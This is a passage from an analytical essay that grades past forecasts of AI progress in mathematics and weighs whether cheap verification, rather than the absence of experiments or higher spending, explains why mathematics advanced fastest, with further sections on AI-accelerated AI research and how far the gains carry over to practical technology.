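| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 80% chance that AI solves the hardest 2026 IMO problem | Solved in July | Right |

A single surprise doesn't prove a low probability wrong, since events with an 8% chance should happen 8% of the time. Results across many forecasts are better evidence of whether the probabilities were accurate.

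### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group created the MATH benchmark, ran a contest with cash prizes for predicting AI scores on MATH and three other benchmarks. The best AI score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) recalls being surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, because most people would score less than that.

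Wei, then Steinhardt's PhD student, guessed 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Wei recalled this when announcing OpenAI's gold-medal score, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Wei, who led the work behind that score, told Sequoia Capital that gold in 2025 had still seemed "really unlikely" in Wei's first week at OpenAI.

The first forecasts came due on 30 June 2022, the same day that a new language model called Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. The forecast was 12.7%, which would have been too high a day earlier. The forecasters were unlucky with the timing, but they had also given almost no weight to a jump of that size. The contest website limited how much uncertainty they could express, but that explains only part of the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, to predict the 2026 score without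 that limit, and 50.3% was already near the 75th percentile of its forecast.

Forecasters then adjusted their predictions. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the next year's score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly faster progress. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had expected a slightly higher score than he did.

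### Christiano and Yudkowsky on IMO gold

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly AI will transform the world. Christiano expects fairly smooth progress, in which weaker systems have large economic effects before much stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for a question that they would answer differently and that would resolve soon, and chose whether an AI would win IMO gold by 2025.

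In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) below 8%. He thought the hardest problems, especially unusual ones in combinatorics, would be very difficult for machines. His estimate was as high as it was because an easy exam might let a system win gold without solving them. Yudkowsky said at least 16% but gave little specific argument. Christiano linked the higher figure to Yudkowsky's general view that the future is hard to predict.

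They scored the exchange in bits, using the ratio of the probabilities they had given to the actual outcome:

credit = log₂(winner's probability / loser's probability)

Yudkowsky gained log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit from the gold result. Without gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. One bit means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Christiano later withdrew his advice that onlookers update this way, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

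Christiano accepted that the July 2025 results met the conditions for gold, but he was right that AI was unlikely to solve the hardest problem. Under a fixed rule, this was normally problem 6, but it was problem 3 if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 didn't count, and AlphaProof had also taken days. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6, which neither gold-medal model solved.

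The exchange was a poor test of whether progress is smooth or sudden, as Christiano said in advance. Few people had worked on theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. His argument for smooth progress also applies mainly to fields with heavy investment. Even so, he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on how much effort people put in than on steady growth in model size.

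The results fit both views, depending on the measure. Google's systems scored 28 points at the 2024 IMO, one short of that year's gold threshold, so gold in 2025 looks like a small step. But in the first tests on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in spring 2025, no language model scored more than 2 out of 42 for proofs in prose, so 35 points at the IMO a few months later looks like a jump. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, discussing the Go program AlphaGo, objected that people can always find a measure afterwards on which progress looks smooth. The commenter also noted that steady work inside a company looks sudden to outsiders. This also applies to OpenAI's unreleased model.

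Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought an AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for allowing more room for surprise, but the result is little evidence about takeoff. In a 2025 comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano judged that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

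### Experts, superforecasters and markets

The IMO figures for experts and superforecasters come from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for four AI questions, on the IMO, MATH and two language benchmarks. Superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and subject experts assigned 24.6%. Better language models would have raised all four scores, so the four mistakes are not independent.

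Traders did better, partly because they could keep updating their forecasts. The Manifold market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky question stood at around 85% at one point but had dropped to between 40% and 45% shortly before the 2025 contest. It may have fallen partly because time was running out. Christiano's conditions were also strict. Developers had to finish the system before the exam, run it within the students' time limit and not choose the best of many separate attempts. A price of 45% means traders thought gold slightly less likely than not, so the result shouldn't have shocked them.

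Some people had been more confident. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a collection of reactions, quotes Mikhail Samin, who bet in 2023 that the chance of gold by 2027 was above 70%.

### Forecasts for the hardest problems

After the 2025 IMO, the mathematician Daniel Litt cautioned that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not "clearly on the horizon" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Research problems take far longer than contest problems, and one of Litt's recent papers solved a problem Litt had been thinking about since 2017. Litt listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and scarce training data among the obstacles.

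The proof came 16 months later. Litt had acknowledged that some or all of the obstacles might disappear soon, so his comments were a reasonable warning about weak evidence rather than a failed prediction. Terence Tao had remarked that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050, about 24 years later than it did.

Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*), and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but his 32% for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was already too low by the end of 2025.

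### Forecasts that were too fast

Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score in 2025 was 40% in a survey of 421 people, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Many respondents had seen o3's results when they answered. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had already passed the median forecast of those who answered before its announcement.

Traders in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* gave a 59% chance that the best score would be at least 50%. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved "no".

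In the same survey, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the actual score was 80.9%. They underestimated progress on two other computing benchmarks. They also expected three AI companies to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Forecasts about AI's effects on the world have more often overestimated the pace of change. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known public predictions by September 2026, and four had failed. Those four were that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, which predicted IMO gold, came true. The site deliberately picks the loudest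 predictions, which are more likely to be exaggerated, so its failure rate doesn't represent forecasts in general.

A larger analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, similarly found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The 2022 tournament's participants were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

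### Why surprise does not measure speed

A result that arrives earlier than predicted shows that the forecast was wrong. It shows that progress accelerated only if the forecast had correctly described the earlier pace. The collection of reactions gives the median predicted date for IMO gold for four successive years, and these dates show how misleading it can be to infer acceleration from an early result.

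| Forecast made in | Predicted year | Expected wait | Actual wait | Expected ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 22 years | 4 years | 5.5 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 7 years | 3 years | 2.3 |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 5 years | 2 years | 2.5 |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | 1 year | 2.0 |

The last column depends on what forecasters believed at the time, so it doesn't measure how much faster than normal AI progressed. It gives both 5.5 and 2 for the same event. Between July 2021 and July 2022, forecasters changed their minds and moved the predicted date 14 years closer, though AI didn't make 14 years of progress in those 12 months.

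Surprising results can also come from luck. In Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published before the 2025 contest, Burnham gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6 or show real creativity. Two models then solved problem 3, but it was much easier than Burnham had expected. More than 15% of the contestants solved it, the highest share for a problem 3 in at least ten years.

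Forecasters had to predict how much a company would spend on a problem as well as how good its models would be. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). That is roughly a century of continuous work by one agent, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, ten times the prize money.

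A test can also change after a forecast is made. In May 2026, trades in the market *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027* implied a 20% to 23% chance. The best score reached 94% by September, but only after Epoch AI had dealt with faulty problems that may have made 90% unattainable.

Forecasts that assumed rapid progress and still proved too slow would be better evidence of acceleration. In January 2026, Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, made ten predictions that assumed rapid progress, two in each of five areas. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that in mid-August, Cotra judged mathematics to be well ahead of the predictions, video and logistics roughly on track, and playing and designing games a bit ahead. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected.

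The surprise in mathematics came from the harder of Cotra's two predictions, a 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science by the end of the year. By August, Cotra thought the mathematics was good enough, but others doubted that AI could explain it well enough to write the paper. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which Cotra had also given a 20% chance. Two tasks per area are too few to compare the speed of progress between areas, and Cotra points out that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

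## Whether the lack of experiments explains the speed

AI progress in mathematics exceeded most forecasts. One possible explanation, based on the compression argument, is that mathematicians never have to wait for laboratory experiments. But computers can also check many mathematical results quickly and reliably, so developers can train models on millions of scored attempts. AI companies also spent fast-growing sums on chips and staff, which might have brought quick progress in any subject they chose.

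Mathematics had all of these advantages at once, so its record alone can't show which mattered most. Comparing it with other kinds of work can help, because some need no experiments but are hard to check, while others need experiments but give a clear score.

### Experiments and checking

| Kind of work | Needs experiments | Cheap to check | How AI has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, much of programming | No | Yes | Solves famous open problems and long software tasks |
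| Judging proposals, choosing research questions | No | No | Mostly worse than experts |
| Raising a model's score on a benchmark | Yes, on computers | Yes | Better than experts in two studies |
| Developing a drug | Yes, in laboratories and patients | No | Can speed up design, but trials still take years |

Software resembles mathematics because a computer can test code in seconds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder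 tasks with checkable answers.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Judging a research proposal doesn't require experiments either, yet models are poor at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to score model-written proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the study kept only the 92 pairs of proposals on which preferences were strong and fairly consistent. Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable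 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Wang reran the test on three newer models and found no improvement, with two scoring near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, November 2026).

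TASTE scores models against human opinion, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Other studies used different standards and found a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals in four areas of computing with the papers researchers later published. The models could find the broad directions a community was working on, but were much worse at turning them into the specific approaches that people pursued. This comparison also measures agreement with people, but it uses what they did rather than what they said they preferred.

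In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. Designing a study for a given question is a fairly well-defined task, but it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking.

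AI safety research is the most useful comparison, because it includes a task with many experiments and a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and flattering users. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used public benchmarks to check whether the fault had lessened. It then tried to improve the score.

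The AI agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, which is evidence that the agents hadn't just learned to exploit the benchmark they were working on.

AI did well at safety research that was full of experiments and badly at safety research that needed none. If a lack of experiments explained the fast progress in mathematics, the opposite should have happened. The difference between the two tasks was that a computer could score the results of the first but not the second.

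*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found much the same in AI research more generally. In this test, a model designs a series of experiments for a fixed problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as twice as good. On this scale, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best human attempts, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. Unlike the models judging proposals, it had a well-defined problem and a measurable outcome.

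These experiments took minutes or hours, so they don't show that progress would be as fast with slower ones. In drug development, for example, Duraisamy imagines an AI system that designs promising candidates in hours, but synthesizing them and testing them in mice and people still takes years. Industry estimates commonly put drug development at 10 to 15 years, including six or seven years of human trials.

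Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, seven of them in trials and regulatory review. If AI cut the other five years to zero, development would be only about 1.7 times as fast (12/7). The trial is both the experiment and the check, since nobody knows whether the drug works until patients have taken it and doctors have waited for the results. Experiments therefore still matter, but mostly because they can be a slow and expensive way to check an idea. The lack of experiments in mathematics is one part of a broader advantage, which is quick and inexpensive checking.

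### Why cheap checking helps, and where companies use it

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scored attempts, so the effort of checking each one matters a great deal. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on more than five million attempts. A program can compare that many answers with the correct ones using very little computing power. If an expert had needed two hours to judge each attempt, marking them all would have taken about 5,000 years of full-time work.

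Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for signs of this effect in four measures of progress. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores and tested how well each predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: a general index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate trends described the progress best, one for ordinary language models and another for reasoning models, which jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast.

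Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, because developers deliberately focused on subjects where a computer can verify the answer.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, suggests that checking alone is not enough. In this test, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems and a computer scores the results. Progress on it did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained for such restricted conditions. But the test has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

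Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Tülu 3, thinks much of the apparent speed comes from where researchers direct their effort. In the 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert argues that popular benchmarks are "training goals" rather than truly unseen tests. Once a new benchmark comes within reach, companies work on it directly. They can't train on its questions, but they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new questions that look almost identical. Lambert's example is FrontierMath, where scores soon rose from almost nothing to more than 20%. A steep rise in scores may then reflect researchers' decision to work on a subject, and be weak evidence of how fast AI is improving in general.

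This is a good explanation of why benchmark scores rise in bursts, but a weaker one of what happened next. A company can buy practice questions that resemble FrontierMath, but it can't buy solved problems that resemble the Riemann hypothesis. In parts of mathematics, language models have now done work that no person had managed, although Lambert also saw no sign in 2025 that they would follow AlphaGo, which became far stronger than any person at Go.

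Lambert's point about effort still applies to open problems, because companies choose which ones to spend money on. Ease of checking probably influences that choice too. A company that proves a famous theorem can publish a Lean file and have strangers confirm it within a day. The company would find it much harder to convince anyone that its model had chosen the right question in political science.

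### How much of the speed money explains

Computing power grew quickly throughout the period. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation used to train the largest models grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year, based on the trend up to 2024. Companies also spent far more on individual problems, including an estimated $10 million or more on Navier–Stokes.

AI is becoming a substitute for hiring. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, according to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

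More spending surely made everything faster, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Biologists and philosophers can use larger models too, so general growth in computing power doesn't explain why mathematics advanced first. The cost of a perfect score on PutnamBench also fell by more than 90% during 2026. If money had been the main cause, the same result should have stayed about as expensive.

Timing is another difficulty, because AI progress has accelerated while the growth of computing power has not, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report*. Steady growth in chips could still produce an acceleration if companies put those chips to better use, and many did move them to reinforcement learning. But that doesn't explain why reinforcement learning worked so well in mathematics. The best available explanation is that results there are easy to check. Money seems to have set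 the general pace of progress, with the subjects whose results were easiest to check gaining the most from it.

### Whether the gains feed back into AI research

If better mathematical reasoning also sped up AI research, the next models would arrive sooner and every field might benefit. The leading companies' published evidence on AI research seems contradictory at first.

In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In November, it reported that agents had completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code to serve models to users.

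*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) describes a much more cautious report from Google DeepMind, which found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

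Both reports can be accurate, because OpenAI counted completed tasks, while Google looked at how quickly its models improved. If agents instantly did 46% of all research work and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.9 times as fast. But OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over to agents. If such tasks made up a quarter of the work, research would be about 1.13 times as fast, a change that would be hard to notice in a capability index. In September, OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity.

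Google's position has since become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight because it was based on measurements, though these may already be out of date.

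The strongest evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

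Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson argues that the result rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, because progress roughly doubled while research labour accelerated and computing power did not. Whether it does depends on where in METR's range the true speed-up lies. In the CES formula with equal weights and ρ = −1, extra labour alone can never double the pace, so a true doubling from AI labour would contradict it. But a speed-up of 1.3 would need only about 1.9 times as much labour, and one of 1.5 would need three times as much, so either would be consistent with even a severe shortage of computing power. Davidson accepts that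 computing power may become a bottleneck later.

AI also seems to help AI research less than tests suggest. A model with a horizon of many hours should finish most tasks that take two to four hours, but OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate. An extrapolation from METR's data gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are, but a great many would have to be impossible to explain a gap that large.

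Naam blames the gap partly on how people build benchmarks, since a task that a computer can score is usually tidier than real work. METR's results on less tidy tasks support this. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving even on these tasks, and METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

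METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a cleaner but narrower result from a controlled trial. People were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial was a pilot on one easily scored task, and it compared two AI models with each other rather than comparing work with and without AI.

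None of this evidence isolates the effect of mathematics on AI research. The clearest direct contribution is still from AlphaEvolve, which cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics may have helped more by improving models' general reasoning, but the same models also trained on code, and the companies' figures can't separate the two effects. It is quite possible that mathematics and AI research sped up together because results in both are easy to check, without either helping the other much.

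### From theorem to technology

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT might seem the new theorem most likely to have a practical use. Engineers express many scheduling, chip-design and software-checking problems as logical formulas like those in 3-SAT. Companies could also adopt a better algorithm almost immediately, because it needs no factory or clinical trial.

The new algorithm has no practical use, because on any formula that fits in a computer's memory it is an exhaustive search. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything more sophisticated than try every combination. The better of its two versions needs at least 2^131071 variables or clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

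That makes it much worse than existing methods. With 50 variables, exhaustive search may have to try about 10¹⁵ combinations, while a method whose time grows by a factor of 1.3 per variable needs about 500,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. Programs engineers use every day also exploit patterns in real problems and can often handle formulas with millions of variables.

Szeider analysed only OpenAI's algorithm. Anthropic's algorithm, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also counts a formula's solutions. It or one of the later simplified versions might become useful at smaller sizes.

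Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, sees this as an old problem in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. When Jack Edmonds found an efficient way to pair up the points of a network in 1965, he had no technical definition of an efficient algorithm, so he called his "good". Theorists later studied how running time grows with problem size. Recht complains that they became absorbed in the resulting puzzles and lost sight of whether anyone could use the answers.

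An impractical algorithm can still lead to a useful one. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first algorithm guaranteed to solve linear programs, a common kind of planning problem, in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It was too slow to replace existing software. Five years later, Narendra Karmarkar found another algorithm with the same kind of guarantee, and it was fast in practice. The 3-SAT algorithm is only weeks old, so it is too early to rule out that it will lead to a practical one, though it is much further from practical use than Khachiyan's was.

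The Riemann hypothesis shows another reason why a great theorem may change little. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for whether a number *n* is prime, which makes a quick calculation with each whole number up to a limit. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, a limit of about 2(ln *n*)² guarantees the answer. Claude and Alpöge's proof therefore turns Miller's test into a proven method.

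But for a number with 2,048 binary digits, that means about four million calculations. Cryptographic software uses a few dozen random numbers instead. With 40 of them, the chance of mistaking a given composite number for a prime is less than one in 10²⁴. Engineers didn't need the theorem because they already had a fast method that was almost certain to be right.

People have put an AI-written proof to use quickly in one narrow case. Claude proved the Lean checker con-leche correct, and mathematicians were using the checker within weeks. Because the theorem was about a particular program, it was useful as soon as people could run that program. There is no clear example yet of an AI-proved theorem changing a technology outside mathematics and proof checking. Most of the major results are less than six months old, though, so the time from proof to application could still turn out to be short.

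### How far mathematics supports the compression argument

The best case for the compression argument is that it predicted the right order of progress across fields. Before language models had won gold at the Olympiad, MacAskill and Moorhouse named mathematics and computer science among the fields where AI would help most. Because they made this prediction in advance, it deserves more credit than a later explanation would. AI then moved from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis in little more than two years, while drug developers still had to wait years for trials.

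However, ease of checking predicts the same order, and it also accounts for cases where the lack of experiments predicts the wrong result. It explains why models can improve other models through hundreds of quick experiments but struggle to judge a written proposal. It also fits AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics, which is hard to state in Lean. On this view, AI should speed up some experimental work quite soon, wherever a fast test gives a reliable score, but should take longer to speed up much of the thinking that people do at a desk.

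Supporters may be right that AI will soon do the hard-to-check work as well. DeepSeek trained one model to grade another's proofs, and models became noticeably better at designing evaluations within a year. But the graders learned from experts who agreed about what makes a proof valid. Researchers agree much less about what makes a question important, as the 77% in TASTE shows, even after the team removed the most disputed pairs.

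### Whether the speed carries over to physical technology

The case against expecting similar speed in physical technology is that even AI's best results there depended on decades of slow work. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does in seconds what used to take a doctoral thesis, but Duraisamy estimates that collecting its training data took about 100,000 years of doctoral work. AI weather forecasts depended on more than 50 years of simulators and measurements. Lean can check a new kind of mathematical argument immediately, but an engineer has to make a new kind of material and measure it.

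Knowing a protein's shape is also only an early step towards developing a drug. AI may greatly improve drug design without shortening the years doctors spend watching for side effects.

Part of this objection weakens over time, because researchers can reuse old data. A good enough simulator also puts engineers in a position closer to a mathematician's, since a computer can score millions of designs before anyone builds one. Better predictions would help with drugs too, because about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Medicine could then make several years' progress in one, even if each drug still took just as long to develop.

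Shortening the wait for a particular drug is much harder. For a tenfold speed-up in the 12-year example, trials and review would have to take about 14 months in total, even if the earlier work took no time. That might be possible for a drug that treats an infection that clears up in days, but not for one whose benefits or side effects take several years to appear.
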